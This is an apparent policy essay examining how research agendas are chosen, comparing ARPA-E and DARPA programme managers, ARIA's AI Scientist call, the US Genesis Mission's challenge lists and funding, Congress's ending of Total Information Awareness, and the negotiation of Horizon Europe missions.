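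ARPA-E's managers adjust projects much more often than they end them. They meet each team every quarter and rate its progress green, yellow or red. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), 55% of the quarterly ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. A project rated red had a 66% chance of staying red the next quarter, but managers did not have to end a project after any set number of bad ratings. The agency ended only 25 of 440 projects early, although the law requires managers to recommend ending projects that fall short.

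Changes to the plan were common. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the share with any milestone change is probably higher because the agency's database did not record changes within an existing milestone. The average project also gained $0.2 million and half a year. Managers sometimes relax a milestone that was too ambitious, or set a harder one when a team succeeds easily. This is sensible in research, where people learn what is possible as they go, but a green rating may then refer to an easier goal than the one the agency first announced.

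In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used ARPA-E's internal data and found that programme managers responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that had their time or funding cut were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. The managers may have correctly identified the weak projects, or the cuts may have caused some of the poor results.

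Frequent changes of manager seem to do less harm than one might expect. About 70% of projects changed managers at least once, and the National Academies found no link between these changes and whether a project ended early or finished with a green or red rating.

### Patents without a business advantage

Publications and ratings measure results only within research. In *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) examined whether the agency's support helped young companies in the market. Using a data set of 1,287 companies, they compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with other American clean-technology firms of similar age. They controlled for each firm's age, line of business, earlier patents and earlier venture capital.

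The ARPA-E firms later filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar firms, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times in the most closely matched comparison. Start-ups that ARPA-E had encouraged to apply and then rejected showed no such advantage. Neither did those funded by the Energy Department's office for efficiency and renewable energy, which plans its funding from the top down.

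The business results were less impressive. The ARPA-E firms did better than the rejected applicants, but they were no more likely than similar clean-technology firms to survive, be bought or sell shares to the public. They also did not clearly raise more venture capital. With only 25 firms, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Its estimate for venture capital was compatible with the ARPA-E firms raising anything from 0.7 to 5.1 times as much as the similar firms.

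Goldstein and colleagues could not tell whether ARPA-E made firms more inventive or was good at finding inventive firms. More than half of the start-ups it funded had already attracted venture capital, compared with 18% of those it rejected. Goldstein and colleagues also point out that ARPA-E celebrates patents, so its managers may encourage teams to file more of them, which would explain part of the doubling.

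### When the model suits a problem

Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney argued in 2018 that the ARPA model suits research that has a clear mission, involves an early-stage technology, and belongs to a field where good ideas are not reaching the people who could develop them. Many technologies improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they mature. A programme manager can make the most difference near the beginning, when several approaches look possible but companies consider all of them too risky. A manager can add less in a field that already moves ideas efficiently from laboratories to firms.

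Arsenic filters might meet these conditions, if chemists have promising materials and no company wants to pay for tests. Lead pipes do not, because plumbers already know how to replace them. The households lack money and someone with the power to dig up the street. A capable manager who has to spend a research budget may still look for a technical answer.

Goldstein has warned against applying the evidence from mission agencies to general science. In a statement published by the University of Cambridge, she said there was "no evidence to suggest this model would work well" for that purpose. Her warning is relevant to ARIA because its mandate covers all of science and technology, although each of its programmes may be narrow enough to meet the conditions.

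Jennifer Gerbi of ARPA-E told ExecutiveGov that in the agency's focused programmes, one director "decides what problem to solve and why". Every three years, ARPA-E also holds an open call for any idea that fits its mission, so applicants can propose work on problems its managers have not noticed. About 2% of those who submit a short concept paper to the open calls reach award negotiations, compared with about 11% in the focused programmes.

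### Programmes for research agents

ARIA has funded research agents directly. Its *AI Scientist Call* (2025) presents AI scientists as a way to make many more attempts at breakthroughs. According to C2D3's *AI Scientists Funding Call*, teams could receive up to £500,000 each for projects of up to nine months. Each system had to handle the whole process from hypothesis to written report, ideally with a fully automated laboratory.

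ARIA specified what the AI systems had to be able to do and let applicants choose what to study. According to ARIA's *AI Scientist*, each team proposed a "base" problem that it was confident its system could solve and an "extension" problem that might be harder. The call drew 245 applications, more than any earlier ARIA call. The projects ARIA chose include work on microbial protein, cancer, nanomaterials and ways of delivering DNA into cells.

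Asking teams to name a problem they are confident of solving is a reasonable way to test a new kind of tool, because each team knows best what its own system can attempt. It would be a poor way to set a public agenda, because teams will choose problems that suit their systems, and nobody has to compare those with more important problems that are a worse fit.

DARPA has kept more of the choice for its managers. The former manager who spoke to Statecraft pitched an AI platform for scientific modelling and data analysis, and after some small pilots built a large programme to automate parts of that work. In 2025 the agency began Exponentiating Mathematics, a programme managed by Patrick Shafto that aims to build an AI "co-author" for pure mathematicians. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, has since approved a programme on security and consensus among groups of AI agents, according to Autonomy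 Global's *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?*. ARPA-H's work is further from research. Its ADVOCATE programme is developing AI agents to help care for people with heart disease.

AI may change the manager's job too. Winchell oversees an internal experiment that compares one manager's judgement with that of a team of experts who use AI to do the same tasks faster. DARPA could learn from the result which is better at designing a programme. The agency would still need someone with the authority to decide what the programme is for, and its best-known public failure came from a decision of that kind.

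### How Congress stopped Total Information Awareness

In early 2002, a few months after the September 11 attacks, DARPA opened an Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan. Its main project, Total Information Awareness, aimed to find terrorists by searching for patterns across government and commercial records. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* lists credit card, medical, travel and police data among these records. DARPA's call for proposals, quoted by the privacy group EPIC, described a five-year plan with working prototypes along the way.

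The project would have done well on most of Heilmeier's questions. Its purpose was easy to explain, its approach was new, and intelligence agencies badly wanted better tools. But millions of people whose records the system might search had reason to object, and DARPA could not tell from the technical case whether they would accept it.

Newspapers reported on the plan in November 2002, and critics attacked both it and Poindexter, whom a jury had convicted over the Iran-Contra affair before a court overturned the verdict. Early in 2003 Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden that would restrict the programme's funding unless the defence secretary, the attorney general and the director of central intelligence reported on it by 20 May. DARPA renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness but continued it. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*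 put spending on the component research at $137.5 million for 2003, and the Pentagon wanted $169.2 million for the next year.

That July, Wyden and another senator drew attention to a separate project in the same office, an online market where traders could bet on political events in the Middle East, possibly including attacks. Its designers hoped the prices would reveal scattered information. The Pentagon cancelled it within a day, and Poindexter soon resigned. Wyden told Government Executive (*Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*, 2003) that discovering the market gave him another reason to press for ending the whole programme.

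In September, House and Senate negotiators ordered DARPA to close the office immediately. The Congressional Record (2003) names a few of the office's projects that could continue, including work on wargaming, early signs of disease outbreaks and automatic processing of foreign languages. Congress also let intelligence agencies keep some of the analysis tools. The text in beSpacific's *From the House Conference Report (108-283), on H.R. 2658* limits their use to lawful military operations abroad and to foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who are not US citizens.

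Congress therefore overruled DARPA on whose records the government may search, a question that technical skill could not settle. But its control was incomplete. Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, But NIMD Lives On* (2003) reported that a related data-analysis programme would continue elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported that core parts of Total Information Awareness had moved to a research group at the National Security Agency, where the public could see much less of them.

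Even this partial correction depended on openness. The call for proposals was public, Congress could see the budget, and EPIC went to court for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. An agency not covered by such a law would be harder to challenge. The correction was also slow. About ten months passed between the first newspaper stories and the order to close the office, which is longer than one of ARIA's AI Scientist projects is supposed to last.

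### Quick decisions by a small circle

An individual manager can back an idea that only one reviewer likes and change the plan within months. Responsibility is also easier to trace to one manager than to a panel, because everyone knows who designed the programme. ARPA-E's managers told the National Academies that their short terms pushed them to make an impact, whereas people in permanent posts tend to build constituencies.

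The people who make these choices have much in common. Of the 32 ARPA-E managers the National Academies counted, 29 were men and all had research doctorates. The agency found managers mainly by word of mouth. ARIA's first chief executive, Ilan Gur, had been one of ARPA-E's founding programme directors, according to Wikipedia's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*. His successor, Kathleen Fisher, had led an office at DARPA. Such people know how to run this kind of agency, but some also come from the industries they fund and later return to them, which gives contractors a chance to influence their choices.

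ARPA-E tells its managers to look for "white space", promising areas that other funders have missed. Someone who knows energy from laboratory work is more likely to notice a neglected type of battery than to notice a family that cannot afford to heat its home. Recruiting more widely would bring in people who notice other gaps, but it would not give them the authority to decide whose problem comes first.

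The ARPA model is therefore most convincing when elected politicians have already set the mission and its limits, and a manager chooses the challenge, target and tests within them. ARPA-E roughly fits this description because Congress wrote its goals into law. ARIA's managers have a much broader choice, and the studies of ARPA-E provide almost no evidence about how well anyone makes that kind of choice.

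## The executive: how the US Genesis Mission chose its challenges

ARPA-E's managers choose problems within goals that Congress wrote into law. For the Genesis Mission, President Donald Trump set the goals in the executive order that launched the programme on 24 November 2025, and officials who answer to him chose the problems. This is close to the presidential control that Truman wanted in 1947. Trump gave most of the work to the Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories and maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

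### A list in 60 days

In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), Executive Order 14363, Trump compared the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to build a computing platform where scientists can train AI models and use AI agents to test hypotheses. Section 4 sets out how officials choose the problems for the platform.

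| Step in the order | Who is responsible | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify at least 20 challenges | Energy Secretary | 60 days | The department published 26 on 12 February 2026 |
| Review the list and expand it with other agencies | The president's science adviser | 30 days after receiving it | The White House announced an expanded list on 22 July 2026 |
| Use the platform for research on the challenges | Participating agencies | None | Agencies pledged more than $5 billion in July 2026 |
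| Update the list | Energy Secretary, after consulting the adviser and other agencies | Every year | The first annual update is still to come |

The Energy Secretary must choose challenges of national importance that he thinks the mission could address. They must span the administration's priority domains. The order names six, though its wording allows others: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors. When the Secretary updates the list of challenges each year, he must consider progress, new national needs and "alignment with my Administration's research and development priorities".

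Section 4 does not require public comment and gives Congress no part in the selection, although the work depends on congressional funding. The order requires a yearly progress report to the president.

Leaving out public comment is not unusual. American law generally requires agencies to invite comments on new regulations, but a list of research priorities is not a regulation. The more significant difference from ARPA-E is that nobody outside the executive had a formal say in either the goals or the problems. If the water agency worked this way, families with lead pipes would learn from the published list that the agency had put arsenic first.

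### The 26 challenges

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* describes each challenge under the same four headings. "Challenge" sets out the problem, and "AI Solution" explains how AI could help. "Justification" usually explains why the department is well placed to do the work, and "National Impact" describes the expected benefits. The challenges fall roughly into four groups, though the department did not rank or categorize them.

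| Group | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 6 | Nuclear power, fusion, nuclear clean-up, the electricity grid, water for energy, underground oil, gas and heat |
| Industry | 6 | Manufacturing, buildings, biotechnology, critical minerals, microelectronics, data centres |
| Discovery science | 6 | Quantum algorithms, quantum systems, automated laboratories, new materials, particle accelerators, fundamental physics |
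| Nuclear weapons and security | 8 | Weapons materials, weapons design and production, research facilities, historic test data, safety rules, emergency response, the spread of nuclear materials, tracing their origin |

The largest group of challenges belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. Weapons do not appear in any of the six domains named in the order. One of the NNSA's challenges includes AI agents that would invent and test new ways of purifying plutonium, then pass only the best options to scientists for review. Whoever defines "best" for those agents will therefore decide which methods the scientists see. The department expects the agents to cut months of work to days.

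The four headings partly overlap with Heilmeier's questions at DARPA, such as what the programme is for and who would benefit, but they leave out its cost, its risks and the tests that would show whether it had failed. An official can also complete all four without comparing the problem with any other. The entries give reasons to think that the department could do the work and that the work would be useful, but both are also true of many problems that are not on the list.

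The format also presupposes that AI is part of the answer. The entry on buildings, for example, lists fragmented permitting as one cause of high construction costs and long delays. Simpler permit rules might help more than better software, but the entry describes only what AI could do. Nelson and Sarewitz's tests for technological fixes could help an agency avoid this mistake.

Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he told staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory he was pursuing it to improve science, not because "we're AI lovers". Gil acknowledged that AI does not yet suit every scientific problem, because some lack the right data and others need methods that do not exist. In his view, a suitable problem has "good data scaling laws", meaning that models get better at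 it as they grow and train on more data.

Gil's test is a sensible way to allocate computing time, but using it to choose national priorities favours problems that scientists have already measured in great detail. At Brookhaven, researchers showed him a physics model built with 300 petabytes of data from a particle collider, and he said its results matched the scaling laws the department was looking for. Few social problems, however serious, have produced nearly as much data.

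### Old projects and too many goals

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, found that the challenges came largely from the department's existing projects at the national laboratories. The nuclear power challenge, for example, builds on Idaho National Laboratory's work on digital twins, which are computer models of real processes. The grid challenge builds on modelling at a laboratory in Colorado.

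The 60-day deadline probably encouraged officials to draw on the laboratories' existing work, because that is the quickest way to fill a list. This approach has practical advantages, since a laboratory with decades of reactor data can start immediately. But it also means the department's past programmes largely determine which national problems officials consider, so a problem that no laboratory has worked on has little chance of making the list.

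IFP would have preferred a shorter list than the department's 26 challenges, and points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal. It argues that a few priorities would each get more money and attention, and that the department could explain them more easily to Congress and the public, especially if it promised measurable results. IFP also thinks the department is trying to do two different jobs, solving particular problems and building a general platform for scientists, and should decide which comes first.

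If the department puts the problems first, IFP wants it to concentrate on areas where the federal government has distinctive strengths, such as basic science, classified research and coordination of the electricity grid. It also wants the department to keep funding small, early-stage ideas outside the challenges.

IFP recognises that officials might resist a shorter list. The national laboratories specialise in different subjects, so it would help some more than others, and members of Congress might oppose a mission that did nothing for their districts. IFP proposes protecting existing work and letting every laboratory compete for the chosen priorities.

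The management case for fewer goals is strong, but it does not settle which goals to keep. IFP's criteria identify where the government is most useful, which may not be where people's needs are greatest. A shorter list would at least force officials to say openly which problems matter more. With 26 challenges, they could postpone much of that decision until they allocated funding.

In March 2026 the Department of Energy invited research teams to apply for about $294 million. IFP noticed that the call covered 21 topics that only partly matched the 26 challenges. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) explains that 17 of the topics came from the challenges and four covered general needs of the mission. Most of the mismatch arises because the official notice of the call, *The Genesis Mission*, does not include nuclear weapons among its topics.

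The department's programme offices then divided each topic into narrower "focus areas". Those under advanced manufacturing, for example, included AI agents for making chemicals and AI for processing materials. A small team had to choose one focus area and stay within it. Specialist officials therefore made many of the choices that researchers would notice most, much as programme managers do at the ARPA agencies.

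### The list grows to 33

IFP had advised the White House to shorten the list, but in July 2026 the White House announced an expanded version that more than 15 agencies had helped to write. The new list, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, contains 33 challenges. Some of the original ones became broader. The challenge on buildings, for example, now also covers roads, bridges and ports.

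The biggest change was in health. The February list mentioned disease only as something that other research might help with, but the July list has four challenges on chronic disease, drug development, childhood cancer and veterans' health. These were added because the health and veterans' departments had joined the mission and brought their own challenges, not because Americans' health had noticeably worsened in those five months.

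Some of the new entries justify a priority by citing the administration's earlier decisions. The chronic disease entry calls its subject a "first-order national priority" because the Make America Healthy Again Commission, which Trump set up in 2025, had designated childhood chronic disease as a national emergency. The childhood cancer entry cites an executive order. An elected president is entitled to set priorities like these. But the citations show only that the list matches what the president already wanted, so they give nobody else a reason to agree.

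### How money changes the choice

A place on the list does not guarantee funding, and the department announced some of the funding two months before it published the challenges. In December 2025 it announced $320 million for AI projects, mostly at its national laboratories, as *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported.

The first awards from the March call followed in July. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 projects, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy. The department had estimated that its large awards would be worth between $6 million and $15 million, so this budget shows that nuclear energy is a priority, which the unranked list did not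 show.

Most of the projects are much smaller. A first-phase team gets between $500,000 and $750,000 for nine months, and after six months the department decides whether it can go further. The team has to show, with numbers, that AI is improving its research enough to lead to a "transformative" capability. The department expects only a small fraction of these teams to win a larger award. The test is reasonable for a programme about AI, but a team could fail it while making good progress on the problem by ordinary methods.

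In October the department announced 12 larger awards worth $159 million and six more first-phase projects, and said the first year's total was 297. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), the 12 include a digital twin of a fusion device, a system for managing geothermal reservoirs and research on the basic particles of matter.

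The $5 billion in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) consists of research awards, datasets and facilities that agencies have promised to contribute. The Defense Department said it was on track to commit more than $1.5 billion, according to the American Institute of Physics, and the Energy Department put in more than $250 million from its own budget for research awards. Companies have separately offered $2.5 billion, partly in computing and access to AI models.

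The White House asked for $1.2 billion in 2027 for a new Energy Department office for AI and quantum technology, which would support the mission and help pay for three new AI supercomputers. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). In November the Senate's appropriations committee recommended a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. The two figures cover different things, so the gap between them does not directly measure how much Congress disagreed with the White House.

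In late November Congress had still not agreed on a final amount. The department was working at 2026 funding levels under a temporary law due to expire on 11 December 2026.

Congress can therefore limit the mission, but cutting its total budget is a crude way to object to its priorities, because the department's officials still decide which challenges lose money. Congress could instead attach conditions to particular projects, as it did with Total Information Awareness. IFP recommends that lawmakers insist on concrete goals before funding them, which would involve Congress in the choice before the money is spent.

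### Whether other research is losing out

The administration expects to spend less on research overall while it expands Genesis. On the day of the $5 billion announcement, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said federal research funding would fall in 2027. Members of Congress questioned him about the cuts (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

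The Energy Department's share of those cuts appears in the president's 2027 budget request, which would cut funding for the department's Office of Science by 13%, to $7.14 billion, and for biological and environmental research by 54%, according to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026). The office's remaining climate and environmental modelling would focus on AI and Genesis. The request would also close a facility that studies the atmosphere, although one of the challenges uses the department's atmospheric observations to predict water supplies.

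The White House said openly that it wanted to stop funding climate research, so it might have proposed much the same cuts without an AI programme. These proposals therefore do not prove that Genesis caused the cuts. The link is clearer for the $1.2 billion office, because the White House planned to pay for it with money that Congress had already approved for hydrogen projects.

In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed others' reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. According to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), he also wants Congress to put more money into research and development generally. This would let Genesis grow without taking money from other science, but neither Gil nor his department can make that decision.

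IFP found that most of the money for the first awards came from the department's regular budget, which may explain why it is hard to tell who is right. Other research loses out if a laboratory ends an experiment to pay for a new AI model, but not if it relabels an existing fusion project as Genesis work. Some relabelling seems likely, since the challenges grew largely from existing projects. Counting Genesis awards would not show how much research has been displaced, but comparing each laboratory's projects before and after the order would.

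Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff at the White House science office under President Biden, is more concerned about the balance of research across the government. He told Tech Policy Press that Genesis should be one part of a larger research portfolio and should not replace other agencies' work (*Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*).

### The National Science Foundation

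The NSF funds research across most of science, and much of it begins with questions that researchers propose themselves. Trump dismissed the agency's board in April 2026. Three months later the NSF's acting director, Brian Stone, pledged the agency's support for the Genesis challenges. Its contributions include $400 million over four years for 20 laboratories that AI can program remotely, and $100 million for AI datasets, according to Mark Skinner of SSTI, a US organisation that promotes regional innovation.

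Scientists in many fields could use these laboratories and datasets, so the NSF has not limited itself to the White House's list. The greater concern is who can object. The dismissals removed the people who approved the agency's main decisions, and the White House budget office's proposed rule would extend presidential control to individual grants.

Members of Congress have objected, though mostly after the fact. In September, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, criticised further changes to the NSF's programmes (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Radical Changes to NSF Initiatives*, 2026). In October she was still waiting for answers about grants the Energy Department had terminated (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Demands Answers to Overdue Oversight Requests Regarding DOE Award Terminations*, 2026). Senate appropriators,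 unlike the House, have proposed a modest increase in the NSF's budget, according to Zhang's news service.

### The case for letting the executive choose

The president's officials produced a national list quickly, publishing it 80 days after the order and selecting the first projects from their call about five months later. A long public consultation could have delayed the list by months while AI systems were improving fast. But the officials lost much of this speed when other agencies joined. The order allowed 30 days to review and expand the list, and the expanded version came out more than five months after the original. Speed also matters less in choosing problems that will guide research for a decade than in choosing short-term experiments.

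A better argument for letting the White House choose the challenges is that it can coordinate agencies. The challenge on chronic disease combines long-running health studies from the health department, chemical monitoring from the Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy Department's supercomputers. None of these agencies can order the others to share data or staff, but the White House can press all of them to do so. Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, told FedScoop that agencies working on health and biotechnology had a "tremendous amount of overlap".

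Agencies can sometimes cooperate without a presidential list. The Departments of Veterans Affairs and Energy have worked together since 2016, and their research on subjects such as suicide and prostate cancer has produced more than 50 scientific publications. A list is more useful when many agencies are involved or when one of them has little reason to help.

The president also has an electoral mandate, which programme managers and scientific panels lack. If Genesis neglects an important problem, voters know who was in charge. This was Truman's main argument, and it is the best one against leaving the choice to experts.

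An electoral mandate has limits, though. The list of challenges did not exist when people voted for Trump in 2024, and probably few of them chose him for his views on topics such as quantum algorithms. Voters also elect Congress, so the president's claim to set priorities is strong but not exclusive. After the elections of November 2026, Democrats expected Lofgren to lead the House science committee and planned to make the administration's science cuts harder to carry out, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026).

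Priorities set by one president can also disappear under the next. The Biden administration proposed a similar AI-for-science programme at the Energy Department, but IFP notes that it never got beyond planning. A future president could revoke Trump's order or use the annual update to replace most of the challenges.

Gil calls Genesis "a decade-long endeavor" and told FedScoop that it cannot reach its full scale "without Congress making it their own". He wants a bipartisan law to make the mission permanent. Congress could use such a law to set the mission's goals itself, or to require public comment before officials revise the list of challenges.

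## Negotiation among governments: Horizon Europe and national missions

The Genesis list needed the approval of one president, but no single person in the European Union has that authority. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and runs programmes, but its main research programme also needs the agreement of the elected European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 member states. The current programme, Horizon Europe, is worth about €95 billion for 2021 to 2027, and a small part of it pays for the EU's five missions.

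### How the EU chose its missions

Choosing the missions took more than three years. In February 2018 Mazzucato, whom the Commission had asked for advice, published her criteria for a mission. It should be bold, realistic, measurable, time-bound and open to competing solutions, and it should bring together different disciplines, industries and kinds of organisation. Her examples were carbon-neutral cities, an ocean free of plastic and a reduced burden of dementia.

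Officials can use these criteria to recognise a well-designed mission, but not to decide which problem to pick, since a mission on dementia could meet them all as easily as one on cancer. Politicians made that choice in spring 2019, when negotiators for the governments and the Parliament agreed on five areas: adaptation to climate change, cancer, oceans and inland waters, climate-neutral cities, and soil and food. They later wrote these areas into the law that created Horizon Europe. Two were close to Mazzucato's examples, but dementia was no longer included.

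The law set the mission areas but not their targets. For each area, the Commission appointed a board of up to 15 people from science, business, public life and civil society. Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, chaired the oceans board. The boards discussed their ideas with citizens in many member states, partly online because of the pandemic, and proposed missions in September 2020. The Commission adopted the final versions a year later.

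Some targets changed during that last year. The soil board had wanted 75% of the EU's soils to be healthy by 2030, but the Commission promised 100 "living labs" and "lighthouses", sites where farmers and researchers test and demonstrate better practices. The cancer board had proposed saving more than 3 million lives. The Commission changed this to improving the lives of more than 3 million people, so a patient who gets better pain relief now counts towards the target.

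The Commission had good reasons to be cautious. A research programme can fund 100 test sites, but it cannot make millions of farmers change how they treat their land, and EU countries measured soil health in different ways. Officials could expect to meet the new target, but it was a much weaker promise, because all 100 sites could open while Europe's soils got worse.

### What the 2023 review found

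Governments and the Parliament limited the missions to 10% of the budget for collaborative research during the first three years. The share could rise only after a positive assessment, which the Commission carried out itself and published in July 2023. According to EUbusiness' *EU Missions in Horizon Europe* (2023), the Commission concluded that the missions were on track to achieve their goals by 2030, but it wanted stronger governance and more money from outside Horizon Europe.

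The finding that the missions were on track deserves little weight. The Commission was judging its own programme less than two years after adopting the missions, when few projects could have produced results. Later progress is easier to see in the number of participants and plans than in the conditions the missions are meant to change.

| Mission | Promise for 2030 | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Climate adaptation | Help at least 150 regions and communities become resilient | More than 300 regional and local authorities have signed the mission's charter |
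| Cancer | Improve the lives of more than 3 million people | Projects on prevention, diagnosis and care are under way, and countries are setting up national hubs |
| Oceans and waters | Restore the health of the ocean and inland waters | Teams are testing solutions in four large sea and river basins |
| Cities | 100 climate-neutral cities | The Commission chose 112 cities, 12 of them outside the EU, and had approved the plans of 92 by May 2025 |
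| Soil | 100 living labs and lighthouses | The first living labs have started work, and the EU passed a separate law on soil monitoring in 2025 |

A city still has to cut its emissions after its plan is approved, and signing a charter does not in itself make a region safer from floods.

All five missions are due to lose their Horizon Europe funding in 2030. The Commission wants the research programme to pay for the missions' research while other EU programmes and national governments pay to spread the results. In Science|Business' *Horizon Europe funding for the EU Missions will end in 2030*, Pirita Lindholm, who directs a network of European regions, objected that the money would stop just as many projects began to deliver. A fixed end date encourages people to finish projects, as it does at DARPA. But Europe will still have polluted rivers and cancer patients when the funding ends, and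 no other programme has to take over the work.

### Why vague missions win agreement

In 1989 the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer studied how a natural history museum in California had worked with amateur collectors, trappers and university officials. The groups wanted different things from the same animal specimens but never had to agree on what the specimens were for. Star and Griesemer called objects like these "boundary objects", which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for everyone to recognise as the same thing.

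In 2023, Matthijs Janssen and colleagues applied this idea to missions, arguing that a mission can help policymakers, researchers and other groups coordinate even though each interprets it differently. A "climate-neutral city", for example, might mean new trams to a mayor, a market for heat pumps to a manufacturer and progress towards a national emissions target to a minister. All three can support the mission without deciding whether to count emissions from residents' flights or imported goods.

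This flexibility is why the OECD's advice to start with imperfect targets can work. A government that insisted on a perfect definition might never start, or might commit to the wrong solution before anyone had tested it.

Vague wording becomes a problem when someone has to spend the money. Horizon Europe spends its money through work programmes, which set out the topics, budgets and conditions of its calls for proposals. A call under the soil mission might fund cheaper sensors or better ways of advising farmers. Both fit the mission, but they will attract different applicants and help different people. The official who drafts the call therefore makes a choice that the politicians avoided, usually with far less public attention.

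The Commission now wants fewer topics with shorter descriptions, so that applicants have more freedom in their approach. The Council agrees. This would shift some of the power to choose objectives from the people who write the calls to the experts who score the proposals. If the soil call asked only for ways to improve soil, those experts would have to decide whether a good sensor was worth more than good advice.

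### The dispute over 2028 to 2034

The EU is negotiating the next Horizon Europe programme, and much of the argument is about who will set its priorities and write its calls for proposals.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would give Horizon Europe €175 billion over seven years and link much of its collaborative research to a new European Competitiveness Fund. The Fund would combine 14 existing funding schemes and cover four broad areas: clean industry, health and biotechnology, digital technology, and security and space. The Commission wants to support promising technologies from the laboratory to the factory and argues that separate programmes make this harder.

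Clément Evroux of the Parliament's research service writes in *Horizon Europe 2028-2034* (2025) that the Fund's own rules and governance would apply to a substantial part of this research. Whoever steers the Fund would therefore gain influence over research priorities. Governments and the Parliament were negotiating over a link between the two programmes without knowing who would control it, because in May 2026 the Commission had yet to explain how the steering would work (Zilli and Lazarovici, *Framework Programme 10 negotiations heat up*, 2026).

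#### What the governments want

At a meeting in December 2025, ministers asked for a larger role. The Slovenian minister, Igor Papič, said member states had to be involved "from start to finish" so that they could support the programme when it was carried out, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers insist on central involvement of Member States in defining priorities*. His argument is practical as well as a claim to authority, since national governments run many of the universities, hospitals and water systems that would use the results.

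The Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), agreed in June, sets out how this would work:

1. The Commission gives an existing committee on European research policy its analyses of new technologies and future needs, along with evidence from interested groups.
2. That committee advises on the programme's overall priorities.
3. The Commission uses the advice to draft a strategy covering several years.
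4. Representatives of the member states discuss the strategy, partly in joint meetings with the committee for the Competitiveness Fund.
5. They send the Commission their recommendations before it prepares the first work programmes. The whole process happens again three years into the programme.

The Commission could ignore these recommendations more easily than the governments' vote on a work programme. For most of the programme outside the Fund, a committee of national representatives would vote on each draft. Approval takes a qualified majority, at least 15 of the 27 countries with at least 65% of the EU's population. If there is no such majority for or against a draft, the committee has given "no opinion". EU rules often allow the Commission to adopt the draft anyway in that case, but the Council's text would prevent this.

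A group of at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population could hold up a work programme just by abstaining. The Commission could then change the draft or take it to an appeal committee, where it might still get its way, so these governments have strong bargaining power but not quite a veto.

The Council would leave one large area to scientists. The European Research Council (ERC) funds projects that researchers propose themselves, in any field, and its scientific council would keep "full authority over decisions on the type of research to be funded". This fits Polanyi's view that scientists should choose their own research problems. The Commission could depart from the scientists' positions only if it thought they had broken the programme's rules.

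The governments' plan has a strong claim to legitimacy because the ministers behind it answer to national parliaments. But the committee members are mostly officials whom few voters could name, and each has a reason to favour topics in which their country's researchers do well. The European University Association found improvements in the Council's text but still had concerns about governance (EUA, 2026).

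#### What the Parliament wants

Christian Ehler, a German member of the European Parliament who leads its work on the programme, thinks the main problem is that the wrong people write the calls for proposals. In Science|Business' *Ehler doubles down on call for expert councils in Horizon Europe* (2026), he says Commission officials lack the technical knowledge to design calls and care too much about whether the money is spent properly. He also complains that they keep following a call once it has gone out, even when it leads nowhere.

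*Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (Ehler, 2026) proposes that public authorities choose the broad priorities and the budget for each. Full-time teams of experts would then design the calls, follow the projects and connect researchers with each other. Two councils, one for competitiveness and one for social challenges, would oversee the teams, with members from science, innovation, industry and civil society. Ehler took the idea of the councils from an expert group that advised the Commission in 2024, and also drew partly on the ARPA agencies.

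Ehler also wanted to keep research separate from industrial policy. He argued that if the Competitiveness Fund set the research agenda, established companies could steer public money towards the technologies they already sell. He cited work by the economist Philippe Aghion suggesting that protecting such companies slows growth. This is a good reason to keep the two programmes apart, though a council with industry members would also need protection from established companies' influence.

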